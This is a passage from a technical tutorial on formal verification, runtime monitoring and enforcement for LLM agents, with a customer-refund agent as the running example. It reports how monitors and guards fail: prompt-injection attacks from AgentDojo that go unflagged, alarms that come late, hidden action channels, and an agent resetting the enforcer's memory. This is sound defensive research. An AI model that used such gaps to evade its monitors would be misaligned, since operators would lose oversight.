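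The method depends on states recurring. If the agent's state includes the full conversation, and every step adds a line to it, no state ever recurs. An agent that ignores a customer forever then produces no loop, so searching for one doesn't reveal the failure. The absence of a lasso proves liveness only for finite systems, or for infinite ones with enough structure to provide a substitute for a repeated state. *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking to Find Shortest Counterexamples* (Schuppan, 2005) extends the reduction to some of these infinite systems, including pushdown systems, which have an unbounded stack, and timed automata, which have real-valued clocks. For an agent, it is practical to replace the conversation with a few flags and counters, as we did above, and make sure that the simplified model allows every step the real program allows.

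### The cost of recognising safety

The simpler search requires knowing that the formula describes a safety property. A. Prasad Sistla showed in 1994 that deciding this is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can do it using memory polynomial in the formula's length, but every known algorithm may take exponential time. If the property is given as a deterministic Büchi automaton, the test takes linear time.

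The next task is to build an automaton that detects bad prefixes. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2001) showed that an automaton that detects *all* of them can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. One of their examples, adapted here to a shop with n customers, shows part of the reason for this size. The rule is that after the first escalation, the next event must come from a customer the agent hasn't seen before. If all n customers have appeared by then, the rule is certain to fail, although no event has broken it yet. To detect this immediately, an automaton must keep track of which customers have appeared, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets.

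If the automaton may wait for one more event, it needs only about n nodes. It guesses which customer will return and checks that guess. Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton *tight* if it accepts every bad prefix and *fine* if it accepts at least one bad prefix of every violating run. For verification, a fine automaton is almost as useful as a tight one because it catches the same faulty systems, perhaps a few steps later.

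For most formulas, a fine automaton is no larger than the usual one for liveness checking. This holds when every violating run has an *informative* bad prefix, one that contains the whole explanation of the failure. For example, G(¬refund ∨ (X idle ∧ X ¬idle)) is a clumsy way to write G ¬refund, because the next step can't be both idle and not idle. A log that ends in a refund is already bad, but it becomes informative only after one more event. Kupferman and Vardi call a safety formula *pathologically safe* if some violating run never has an informative prefix, and they expect such formulas to be rare. The exponential growth is in the length of the rule, not the size of the agent, and rules like the shop's are short.

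### What recent proofs assume about the learned part

Most published proofs for agent workflows treat the language model as we did, as a source of arbitrary choices. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) verifies protocols by which several agents share resources and exchange messages. Wherever an agent must decide something, such as whether to approve a draft, the TLA+ model contains an "either/or", and the model checker explores both branches under every order of events. Message queues have a maximum length, and the checker reports any run that exceeds it. All 48 test protocols eventually passed, each after at most four repairs.

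Xia and colleagues check protocols for mutual exclusion, deadlock and a clean finish. A deadlock is a reachable state from which no agent can continue, so its absence is a safety property. They don't check liveness, so an agent may still wait forever while others keep working. The proof also assumes that agents follow the protocol. Each agent gets its part of the protocol in the prompt, and a runtime monitor blocks undeclared channels and locks but doesn't enforce the order of steps. In 8.8% of the monitored runs, agents deadlocked because they departed from that order. In a paired comparison, verified protocols still cut the rate of deadlock and fruitless looping from 31.1% to 14.1%.

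In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) extract the workflow graph directly from the code of four agent frameworks. They combine it with an automaton for each safety rule and search for a path that violates the rule. The proof assumes that the extracted graph is correct and doesn't change while the agent runs, and it doesn't cover the content of the model's output. They tested the tool on 18 workflows that they built themselves, and 55% broke a rule requiring human review. This figure doesn't measure how common the fault is.

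Their tool also checks that every reachable node has some path to an exit. This check catches loops with no way out, but it verifies the branching-time requirement AG EF exit, not F exit. A workflow that retries a tool until the model accepts the result passes, even if the model never accepts one. In a finite graph, the check does imply F exit under strong fairness, the assumption that every arrow available infinitely often is eventually taken. As discussed above, this assumption is doubtful for an arrow that the language model selects.

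*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* proves by induction that every execution of an agent behind its guard complies with the specification if it ends safely. Like partial correctness, this does not guarantee that any execution ends safely, since the guarded agent may stop with an error instead. *Lean4Agent* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to verify workflow specifications before deployment, with conditions that must hold before and after each step. Its result is also conditional, because it depends on assumptions about the steps.

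Proofs about neural controllers, which steer robots and similar machines, can include the learned part itself, because a controller is a fixed function from measurements to commands and engineers often have equations for how the machine responds. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) trains controllers for groups of machines together with certificates of safety and liveness, then verifies the result. A reach-while-avoid certificate serves as both an invariant and a ranking function. It keeps the system away from the unsafe region and shows progress towards the goal. For systems with random disturbances, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) instead uses certificates that bound the probability of success. These proofs don't assume that the network behaves well, but they do rely on the equations. If a robot's wheels slip in a way the equations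 omit, the certificate no longer covers the robot's behaviour.

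## What a monitor can conclude from an unfinished run

A proof covers a model of the agent, and the real agent may depart from the model. To find out what its agent actually does, the shop can add a *monitor*, a program that reads the run as it unfolds and reports verdicts without changing it. At any moment the monitor has seen only a prefix, so it can give one of three verdicts on a property:

- *Violated*: the prefix is bad, so no continuation satisfies the property.
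- *Satisfied*: the prefix is good, so every continuation satisfies the property.
- *Undecided*: some continuations satisfy the property and others violate it.

The first two verdicts are final because a bad or good prefix remains so however the run continues. "Undecided" may later change to one of these verdicts, or it may last forever.

### A monitor for the authentication rule

The rule "no refund until authenticated" is ¬refund W authenticate. A monitor for it needs two small automata, one for the rule and one for its negation, ¬authenticate U refund.

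| Automaton | At node | on authenticate | on refund | on any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | waiting | go to checked | no arrow | stay |
| Rule | checked | stay | stay | stay |
| Negation | clean | no arrow | go to broken | stay |
| Negation | broken | stay | stay | stay |

The monitor feeds each event to both automata. If the automaton for the rule has nowhere to go, no continuation can satisfy the rule, so the verdict is "violated". If the automaton for the negation has nowhere to go, no continuation can violate the rule, so the verdict is "satisfied". Here is the monitor at work on one run:

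| Event read | Rule | Negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | waiting | clean | undecided |
| request | waiting | clean | undecided |
| idle | waiting | clean | undecided |
| authenticate | checked | nowhere to go | satisfied |
| refund | checked | nowhere to go | satisfied |

If the third event had been a refund, the rule's automaton would have had no transition for it, and the verdict would have been "violated".

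Peled and Havelund (2019) explain in *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability* that the same method works for any formula of linear temporal logic. The monitor first deletes useless nodes, as in the construction of the safety part. If an automaton has several arrows for one event, the monitor tracks every node the automaton could be at. A complete monitor built in advance can reach the doubly exponential size that Kupferman and Vardi found, but updating the sets of nodes as events arrive takes at most exponential time per event.

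This monitor can stop after the first authentication. A monitor for the stricter rule G(request → (¬refund W authenticate)), which requires a fresh check after each request, can never return "satisfied", because after any prefix, another request followed directly by a refund would violate the rule.

### Which verdicts each class allows

If a run violates a safety property, the monitor reports the violation after finitely many steps, but it cannot always confirm compliance. It can never confirm G ¬refund, because a refund may always come next. It can confirm the authentication rule once the agent authenticates someone, but not if the agent idles forever. The monitor reaches a final verdict on every run only if the property is both a safety and a guarantee property, such as request ∧ X authenticate.

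For guarantee properties, by contrast, the monitor confirms every run that satisfies the property but may be unable to refute runs that violate it. It can refute a violation of ¬refund U authenticate only if the agent issues a refund before authentication, and it can never refute a violation of F escalate.

A monitor can never reach a final verdict on the settlement rule, G(request → F answer). The rule is a liveness property, so it has no bad prefixes. It also has no good prefixes, because another request may always arrive and go unanswered. A monitor can't reach a final verdict on GF idle or FG idle either.

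The shop's full specification combines the authentication rule with the settlement rule, and a monitor can reach a final verdict on it only in some runs. If the agent issues a refund before authenticating anyone, the monitor can report a violation. Once the agent has authenticated someone, only the settlement rule can still fail, so no final verdict is possible from then on. Almost every normal conversation reaches this point within a few steps.

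### When a property counts as monitorable

Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks proposed a test for whether monitoring is still worthwhile. A property is *monitorable after a prefix* if some finite extension of that prefix leads to a final verdict. The usual definition calls the property itself *monitorable* if this holds after every prefix. The three formulas behave differently:

- ¬refund W authenticate is monitorable. If there is no verdict yet, a refund or an authentication at the next step produces one.
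- G(request → F answer) is not monitorable after any prefix.
- (¬refund W authenticate) ∧ G(request → F answer) is monitorable at the start, because a refund would violate it, but not after an authentication.

The third formula exposes an ambiguity in the definition of monitorability, which Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues point out in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*. Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability only for a property and a prefix together. Most later work requires a property to be monitorable after every prefix, which excludes the shop's specification. But Pnueli and Zaks called a property non-monitorable only when it is non-monitorable after *all* prefixes, which would count the specification as monitorable. The earliest use of the stricter definition that Aceto and colleagues found is by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, who call a prefix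 *ugly* if no extension of it is good or bad. Under that definition, a property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes.

Even this class does not match any level of the Manna–Pnueli hierarchy. It contains every obligation property, because such a property combines finitely many safety and guarantee properties, and we can extend any prefix to settle these one by one until the whole combination has a final verdict. But it also contains some properties outside the obligation class. For example, if the shop replaces its authentication rule with the fresh-check version, the full specification becomes monitorable, since a request followed by a refund can violate it after any prefix. The specification is still a recurrence property and not an obligation property.

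### A dispute over the definition

Under the strict definition, a verdict always remains possible but may never come. Aceto and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has three events: failure, success and recovery. Their requirement is that failure never occurs and success eventually does (G ¬failure ∧ F success). It has the same form as "never refund, and escalate at some point".

This requirement is monitorable under the strict Pnueli–Zaks test, because a failure can still follow any prefix without one, and the monitor would then report a violation. But a run of endless recoveries also violates the requirement, and no monitor can report that violation. Nor can a monitor confirm that a run with one success followed by endless recoveries satisfies the requirement, since a failure may still come. Under other definitions, including one by Fred Schneider and an earlier one by Aceto and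 colleagues, the possibility of a verdict is not enough, and the requirement is not monitorable.

Aceto and colleagues require only that a monitor be *sound*, meaning that its verdicts never contradict the property. A monitor that never gives a verdict is sound for every property, so they rank properties by what else a sound monitor can guarantee: at least one possible verdict, a verdict that stays possible throughout the run, detection of all violations or of all satisfactions, or a verdict on every run. They don't single out one of these guarantees as the right one, and the choice depends on what the monitor is for. A monitor that checks input from an untrusted supplier has to catch every violation, while weaker guarantees may be enough for a best-effort bug-finding tool.

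They also claim that an often-cited definition by Yliès Falcone and colleagues is inconsistent. The definition covers finite runs as well as infinite ones, so a finite log can itself satisfy or violate a property. In Aceto and colleagues' restatement, a property is monitorable if no finite run that satisfies it gets the same verdict as one that violates it. Falcone and colleagues claimed that, with the three verdicts above, exactly the safety and guarantee properties meet this condition.

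The counterexample is GF success. No finite run satisfies it, so there are no two runs to compare, and it passes automatically. But it is neither a safety nor a guarantee property, and no monitor can give a final verdict on it. Aceto and colleagues trace the mistake to a lemma whose proof assumes that a property containing no finite runs, or all of them, must be a safety or guarantee property. The counterexample takes a few lines to check and refutes the claimed equivalence. The underlying idea still works if one looks directly for good and bad prefixes instead of comparing finite runs.

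### Always, sometimes or never

Peled and Havelund replace the yes-or-no question with two questions: whether a monitor always, sometimes or never detects violations of a property, and whether it always, sometimes or never confirms satisfactions. The combined answers give nine groups, shown here with examples for the refund agent.

| | Satisfaction always confirmed | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
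| **Violation always detected** | request ∧ X authenticate | ¬refund W authenticate | G ¬refund |
| **Sometimes** | ¬refund U authenticate | (¬refund W authenticate) ∧ (request → F answer) | G ¬refund ∧ F escalate |
| **Never** | F escalate | G ¬refund ∨ F escalate | G(request → F answer) |

The top row contains the safety properties, the left column the guarantee properties, and the bottom row the liveness properties. Peled and Havelund call the right column *morbidity*, meaning that every prefix can still be extended to a violation. They call the middle cell, which none of the four classes covers, *quaestio*, Latin for "question".

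All safety and guarantee properties are monitorable in the strict sense, and monitoring a property in the bottom right cell yields no information. The other three cells each contain both monitorable and non-monitorable properties. For example, G ¬refund ∧ F escalate is monitorable, but the shop's full specification, which is in the same cell, is not. Peled and Havelund call properties like the full specification *weakly monitorable*, because monitoring them is useful until an ugly prefix occurs. The classification also appears in their journal article, *On monitoring linear temporal properties*.

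They suggest computing in advance which verdicts each state of the monitor can still lead to. The monitor can then report that "violated" is the only verdict still possible, or that no verdict is possible any more, and stop. For the full specification, it would stop at the first authentication. Deciding whether a formula is monitorable can take memory exponential in the formula's length, but this check runs only once, before deployment.

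### Provisional verdicts

A permanent verdict of "undecided" is of little use to an operator watching the settlement rule. A common solution is to split it into two provisional verdicts, according to whether the log so far meets the requirement. For the settlement rule, the verdict is *currently satisfied* if every request in the log has an answer, and *pending* otherwise.

| Event | Provisional verdict |
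|---|---|
| request | pending |
| idle | pending |
| escalate | currently satisfied |
| request | pending |

A monitor that gives provisional verdicts can report something about every property, including GF and FG formulas. However, Aceto and colleagues note that it may have to revoke a verdict at the next step.

How to read a sequence of such verdicts depends on the class of the property. The settlement rule is a recurrence property, so a run satisfies it exactly when the verdict "currently satisfied" occurs infinitely often. A persistence property such as FG idle requires that verdict to become permanent. Each return to "currently satisfied" is therefore somewhat reassuring under the settlement rule, but under FG idle each loss of that verdict is a reason for concern, even though no single loss is a violation.

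The monitor can also list pending requests by age, so that staff can take over the oldest ones or check that none remain before they replace the agent with a new version. To do this, the monitor has to match answers to requests by case number, which the formula alone does not do. If pending requests were counted as violations, an agent that is about to answer would wrongly fail, and if they were counted as successes, staff could overlook neglected customers.

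Outside information can turn a pending verdict into a final one. If the shop closes the session for good and the monitor can observe this, the monitor has the whole run and can decide any requirement. If the monitor has information that the agent's process has crashed and cannot restart, it can report an open request as a violation. Aceto and colleagues describe such methods as *grey-box monitoring*, because the monitor uses information about the system as well as the log. Its verdicts are only as reliable as that information. A time limit on the answer would also make the verdict final, but it would change the requirement.

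### False alarms on recorded runs

A sound monitor makes no mistakes about the events it reads, but it can still raise false alarms about the agent if the log omits relevant events or the rule forbids more than the shop intended.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by replaying recorded runs through an existing monitor, MonPoly, without running any agent. Its five rules require approval before a risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. All five have the same form as G(refund → O authenticate), so they are safety properties.

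Most of the recordings come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether instructions hidden in emails and other data can hijack an agent. For GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.0% to 37.8%).

The false alarms occur because the AgentDojo user sends only one message, at the start, so no log contains an approval. The rule "pay only after approval" therefore becomes "never pay", and the monitor flags every payment. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work is mostly payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs. In the travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs. Across 22 models, the share of benign runs flagged ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%.

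More specific rules reduced false alarms. One rule flags a transfer only if the payee never appeared in earlier account data. Compared with the general payment rule, it cut alarms on benign banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email recipients cut alarms on benign runs from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 benign banking runs and 46 benign email runs. Pooling the runs of all models gives a firmer estimate, with the specific rules removing alarms on 75 of 700 benign banking runs and 37 of 1,376 benign email runs. Kekatos and colleagues report that both reductions are statistically significant, but a more specific rule can only remove alarms, so the size of the reduction is more informative than its direction.

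The results also depend on how events are labelled. The study assigned tools to kinds of action by keywords in their names, and the keyword "ack", for an acknowledgement, initially matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. After the researchers corrected such errors, the labels exactly matched hand-assigned ones for 87% of a set of 54 tool names. Under other reasonable labellings, the false-alarm rate on AgentDojo ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%. Evaluating the formulas is the most dependable part of the process. On a second collection of attacks, four monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged exactly the same 347 of 483 cases.

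Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, not for blocking actions. Even review could be laborious. If 100 of 10,000 runs were successful attacks, then at the measured rates the monitor would flag about 70 of them along with 2,900 benign runs, so only one flagged run in 42 would be an attack. The alarms may also come late. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks and only at that call in 17.7%. In the rest, no rule fired.

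Better logs record whether the user approved an action. In τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, agents must ask users to confirm changes. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the change in 1,039 of its 1,980 recorded runs. With such logs, the rules could tell approved actions from unapproved ones. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

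*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 29.3% figure as a result about formal monitors over recorded traces, without mentioning the missing approvals. The paper's own experiment tests checks made when an agent writes to a database after someone else has changed the data. When the change was harmless, a check triggered by any change stopped 100% of the writes, and one that compares version numbers stopped 80%. A check of the conditions that make the write safe stopped none. As with the payee rule, a condition closer to the real requirement gave fewer false alarms.

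*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests misuse monitors on synthetic traces and reports that they raise false alarms on refusals, even though an agent that refuses a harmful request has prevented the harm. It also reports that, on one of the benchmark's two tracks, monitors that judged the agent's actions placed their first flag within the harmful stretch in only 33–50% of harmful traces.

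## Which requirements can be enforced while an agent runs

A monitor can report an unauthenticated refund, but by then the shop has paid the money. To prevent the refund, the shop needs an *enforcer*, a program between the agent and its environment that can block, delay, insert or replace actions. Which requirements an enforcer can guarantee depends on which of these it can do.

### Enforcers that can only halt the agent

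Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied enforcers with a single power. They follow the agent's steps and shut the agent down if its next step would break the rule. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems belong to this group. Such an enforcer can enforce only safety properties, because it works under these restrictions:

- It reads one run, so the rule must be a set of runs. This excludes rules that compare runs, such as the ban on letting a health note influence refunds.
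- It can't read ahead, and the agent may stop at any moment. If a log breaks the rule as it stands, the enforcer must prevent that log even if a later event would put things right, because the later event may never come.
- It has to reject a violating run after finitely many steps.

So every violating run has a prefix at which the enforcer steps in, and it may step in only if no continuation of that prefix is acceptable. Every violating run therefore has a bad prefix, which makes the rule a safety property. The settlement rule, G(request → F answer), is not a safety property. If the agent stops right after a request, the customer never gets an answer, so a halting enforcer would have to prevent the request itself.

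Schneider describes these enforcers as *security automata*, automata for safety properties that run alongside the agent. The one below enforces two of the shop's rules: no refund before authentication, and no refund after an escalation.

| At node | on authenticate | on refund | on escalate | on any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchecked | go to checked | halt the agent | go to handed over | stay |
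| checked | stay | stay | go to handed over | stay |
| handed over | stay | halt the agent | stay | stay |

If the agent tries "request, authenticate, escalate, refund", the enforcer lets the first three events through and halts the agent before the refund. The shop could also run a separate automaton for each rule, since enforcers that halt the agent enforce all of their rules when run in parallel.

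One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. This is stricter than a ban on leaking the file, because it also blocks unrelated messages. The shop could similarly forbid the agent to open the health note. That ban is a safety property and implies the original rule, so a halting enforcer can enforce it in place of the original.

Halting an agent can also violate other requirements. If the enforcer stops an agent that tries to refund an unauthenticated customer, the run becomes "request, idle, idle, …", which satisfies the authentication rule but violates the settlement rule. Schneider describes a seller who, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except deliver the service. The automaton for this rule can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop.

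A halting enforcer cannot enforce some safety properties either. The rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but halting the agent cannot prevent a violation because the clock keeps running. If the limit counts the agent's steps instead, halting satisfies the rule, but the person waiting still doesn't get the resource.

The guarantee also assumes that the enforcer intercepts every relevant action. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and the automaton must recognise them all. If the refund agent can also issue store credit, the shop must decide whether that counts as a refund. The agent must also have no way to alter the automaton's memory, or it could set the current node to *checked* itself.

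### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied enforcers, which they call *edit automata*, that can suppress the agent's actions and insert actions of their own. They require an enforcer to be *sound*, meaning that the actions actually carried out always meet the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that a run that already meets the rule passes through unchanged, or at least with an equivalent effect. Without transparency the problem would be trivial, because an enforcer could ignore the agent and escalate every request.

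If both conditions hold and "unchanged" is taken literally, a halting enforcer can enforce exactly the safety properties that the empty log satisfies and for which a program can decide whether a finite log complies. Edit automata can enforce more. Suppose an agent orders supplies for the shop under the rule that every purchase is eventually followed by a payment, G(purchase → F pay). A halting enforcer can't enforce this rule, because no payment has arrived when the agent makes the purchase. An edit automaton can hold the purchase back and let the agent continue as if it had gone through.

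| Agent attempts | Enforcer's response | Actions carried out so far |
|---|---|---|
| purchase | holds it back | none |
| check stock | holds it back | none |
| pay | releases all three | purchase, check stock, pay |
| purchase | holds it back | purchase, check stock, pay |

The enforcer must also delay the stock check, because transparency requires it to keep the actions in their original sequence. If the agent stops after the second purchase, the supplier never receives that purchase order, and the actions carried out comply with the rule.

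This method works if compliant runs keep returning to a point where the log is acceptable as it stands. Ligatti and colleagues define an *infinite renewal property* as one that an infinite run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes satisfy it. They prove that edit automata can enforce every such property, again provided that the empty log complies and that compliance of finite logs is decidable. Renewal properties include all safety properties, some liveness properties and some that are neither. An example of the last kind is a property that allows a user to collect credentials and log in any number of times, but never as the administrator. Edit automata can also enforce a few properties outside this class. If only one acceptable continuation remains and the enforcer can compute it, the enforcer can carry it out itself.

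Renewal properties closely match the recurrence class. Let Φ be the set of finite logs that comply with a renewal property. An infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are in Φ, so the compliant infinite runs form the recurrence property R(Φ). Conversely, any recurrence property R(Φ) becomes a renewal property if we count exactly the finite logs in Φ as compliant. If Φ lacks the empty log, we can add it, because one extra prefix can't change whether infinitely many are in Φ.

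Falcone and colleagues reached the same class by starting from the Manna–Pnueli hierarchy. They extended its classes to finite runs and found that an enforcer that can store actions and release them later can enforce the recurrence class, which they call "response". Persistence properties are not enforceable in general. For example, under the rule that retries must eventually stop, every finite log is acceptable, so the enforcer never holds an action back and an endless series of retries passes through.

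The choice of Φ can determine whether an enforcer ever releases an agent's actions. Suppose every purchase needs its own payment, and a finite log complies only if the agent has paid for everything in it. An agent that always places a new order before paying for the last one still pays for every purchase eventually. But after the first purchase something is always unpaid, so the enforcer would hold everything back forever. Ligatti and colleagues show the same problem with resources that a program must open and later close.

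As a set of infinite runs, this payment rule is still a recurrence property, so a different Φ fits it. We could accept every log in which nothing is unpaid or the agent has just paid for the oldest unpaid purchase. The enforcer would then release orders the agent hasn't paid for, and if the agent stopped then, the shop would owe the supplier money.

### Actions that cannot wait

A tool-using agent usually needs the result of one action before it can choose the next. If the enforcer holds back a call to the identity service, the language model doesn't get the reply it needs to determine whether the customer is genuine. The enforcer could make up a reply, but everything the agent did next would then be based on it.

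Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a program that sends an e-mail and waits for the response. An enforcer can't simulate sending the e-mail, observe what the program does with the response, and only then send or block the e-mail. Actions that depend on time raise a similar problem, because a price looked up an hour later may be different. An enforcer may also be unable to insert an action because it lacks a secret key that the action requires.

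Buffering works best when the shop controls both the action and its result. A database transaction, which Ligatti and colleagues use as a comparison, can collect changes in a draft and make them permanent only at the end. The agent can read the draft as if the changes had already taken effect. A shop can buffer entries in its own order system this way, but not a bank transfer, a message to a customer or a question to a colleague.

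Some events never pass through the enforcer. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) therefore distinguishes *controllable* actions, which the enforcer can prevent, from actions it can only observe. The refund agent's own actions are controllable, while customers' requests and the passage of time are only observable. An enforcer that works by blocking actions can enforce a safety property only if no event it can only observe can make a compliant log violate that property.

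| Rule | Event that breaks it | Can blocking enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No refund before authentication | a refund by the agent | yes |
| No action after a stop order | an action by the agent | yes |
| Never more than three open requests | a request from a customer | no |
| No customer cancels a return after the refund | a cancellation by the customer | no |

All four rules are safety properties. The time limit that Schneider found unenforceable has the same problem as the last two rules, because the event that breaks it is a tick of the clock, which the enforcer can't block. The shop could prevent cancellations after a refund by blocking all refunds, but that would also block refunds in runs where nobody cancels, so the enforcer wouldn't be transparent.

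### Shields

When the environment can cause a violation, the enforcer may have to intervene several steps earlier, while the agent still has a safe alternative. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) uses a game to determine when to intervene. The agent and its environment take turns, and the environment wins if the system reaches a bad state. The agent's *winning region* is the set of states from which it can avoid bad states forever, whatever the environment does. A *shield* is an enforcer that permits an action only if the system stays in this region however the environment responds.

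Suppose the shop may pay out at most 500 euros in total. The agent can offer vouchers worth 200 euros each, and customers decide whether and when to redeem them for cash. After each step by the agent, customers may redeem one voucher, and the shop has to honour it. A shield finds the winning region by elimination:

1. Remove every state in which the shop has paid more than 500 euros.
2. Remove every state from which, whatever the agent does, customers can reach a removed state.
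3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.

The state "400 euros paid, one voucher outstanding" is removed first, because redeeming that voucher brings the total to 600. The state "200 euros paid, two vouchers outstanding" is removed next, because one redemption leads to the state just removed. In the following round, "nothing paid, three vouchers outstanding" is removed for the same reason. The shield therefore blocks the offer of a third voucher, even if the shop has paid nothing so far. A guard that checks only the total paid would allow the offer and then be unable to prevent the last payment.

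This condition is stronger than machine closure, which requires only that some good continuation exists. After the third offer, there is still a continuation in which customers lose their vouchers, but the agent can't bring it about. A shield may give the agent a list of permitted actions in advance, or it may let the agent choose and then replace the chosen action if it is unsafe.

The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the environment. If the shop's model omits the fact that customers can redeem vouchers at another branch, the computed region may include unsafe states. A model that includes responses that never occur makes the shield too strict. The possible responses are hard to list when a language-model agent can browse the web or write to strangers.

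### Two enforcers for language-model agents

Agent-C, the guard in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks each tool call before it runs. It translates the rules and the log into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formulas true. The solver checks whether the log, with the proposed call added, can still be completed to a finite run that follows the rules. If the solver finds no such completion, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

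Agent-C blocks a call that would create a bad prefix. Its rules may include liveness requirements, such as "every opened file is later closed", but until the agent tries to finish, Agent-C enforces only their safety closure. The solver then checks whether the log complies as it stands, and if it doesn't, the run ends with an error. Besides the guarantee for whole runs described earlier, the paper proves that every tool call Agent-C allows keeps the log completable.

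If the model fails to produce an acceptable call within a fixed number of attempts, the guard substitutes a call named *emit_error*. This call changes nothing outside the agent and only gives the model a message about what went wrong. Since no rule mentions *emit_error*, it can't break any of them.

*Soteria* adds a plan to the guard. Before acting, the language model writes a plan with branches, and a verifier checks every path through it against the rules. For example, if a rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, the verifier checks that every path ending in success includes that step. The agent may deviate from its plan, so a monitor also checks each call and blocks safety violations. The monitor checks liveness requirements only when the task is complete, so it can detect a missing step but not perform it.

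Agent-C and *Soteria*'s monitor would treat a dead end differently. In the earlier example, a refund that is owed must be paid, but no refund may be paid after an escalation. If a refund is owed, Agent-C would block the escalation because no compliant completion would remain. *Soteria*'s monitor would allow the escalation, since it breaks no safety rule by itself, and would rely on the verified plan to avoid that step. But Agent-C gives less assurance than a shield, because it checks only whether a compliant completion exists, not whether the customer and the tools will respond as that completion requires.

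The table shows selected results on customer-service tasks and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer procedures such as managing files. The first figure in each cell is for the model without a guard.

| Guard | Model | Tasks | Compliant runs | Completed and compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Qwen3-8B | retail | 23.5% → 100% | 11.3% → 42.1% |
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
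| Soteria | GPT-5.4-mini | retail | 86.0% → 100% | 20.2% → 35.1% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6 | retail | 87.7% → 100% | 46.5% → 90.4% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6 | Toolathlon | 55.8% → 100% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The 100% figures show that the guards work as designed, but not that the rules capture what the shop wants, because each evaluation measures compliance with the same kind of formal rules that the guard enforces. *Soteria* corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so "no violations" means no violations of the final rules.

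Agent-C's tests with hostile users are more informative, because they also measure harmful outcomes. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the malicious request in 5 of 17 retail tasks, and with Agent-C it did so in none. But the guard slows the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, the average time for an ordinary task rose from 333 to 480 seconds.

*Soteria*'s results also separate the effects of the plan and the monitor. On airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini complied in 80% of runs with verified plans alone, and in all runs once the monitor was added. Gemini 3 Flash went from 58% to 100%. A correct plan evidently guarantees little if the agent can ignore it. *Soteria* has a strict mode that permits only the steps in the plan, but it also blocks harmless actions, such as looking up a second reservation at the customer's request.

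*Soteria*'s advantage in completed tasks is less certain than its compliance figures. In the main comparison on airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, it completed 60% in compliance with the rules, against 50% for AgentSpec, a guard that uses rules but no plans. In five repeated runs with fewer planning attempts, the averages were 50.8% and 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### What blocking cannot supply

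The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviews 38 studies and finds that runtime monitoring, which it takes to include blocking, is the most mature enforcement strategy. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. But the survey concludes that the guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. It rates the certainty of the evidence as "Very Low" for seven of the field's nine principal claims, since most of them rest on one or two studies in narrow domains.

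For a safety property, checks on single steps can guarantee the entire run, provided each check takes the full log into account, as Agent-C's does. These guards have "short horizons" only in the sense that they don't check future steps. They can ensure that the agent hasn't yet done anything forbidden, but not that its present course will lead to a finished task.

An enforcer can secure many safety properties without trusting the language model. It needs a correct rule, control over the relevant actions, and a harmless step that is always allowed, such as idling or *emit_error*. If the model proposes a forbidden action, the enforcer can take the harmless step instead. This is why Qwen3-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both reach full compliance when Agent-C enforces the rules, although one completes about half as many retail tasks as the other.

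Completing a task requires a capable model or a backup that can do the work. The shop's program already has a backup for the settlement rule, because it escalates automatically when the step counter reaches 0. This isn't transparent, as it may override an agent that was about to answer, but it ensures that the customer gets an answer. The backup works because escalating takes no judgement and the rule accepts an escalation as an answer. If the shop accepted only a correct decision on the refund, the backup would have to assess the claim, which is the work the shop gave the language model.

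## Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

The refund agent's step counter guarantees customers an answer within 11 steps of the request, which is more than the settlement rule requires. A rule with such a limit is a *deadline requirement*. It is also called "bounded liveness", although these rules have bad prefixes and so aren't liveness properties.

The formula F≤k p means that p holds now or at one of the next k steps. It abbreviates a formula with nested X's. For example, F≤2 answer stands for answer ∨ X(answer ∨ X answer).

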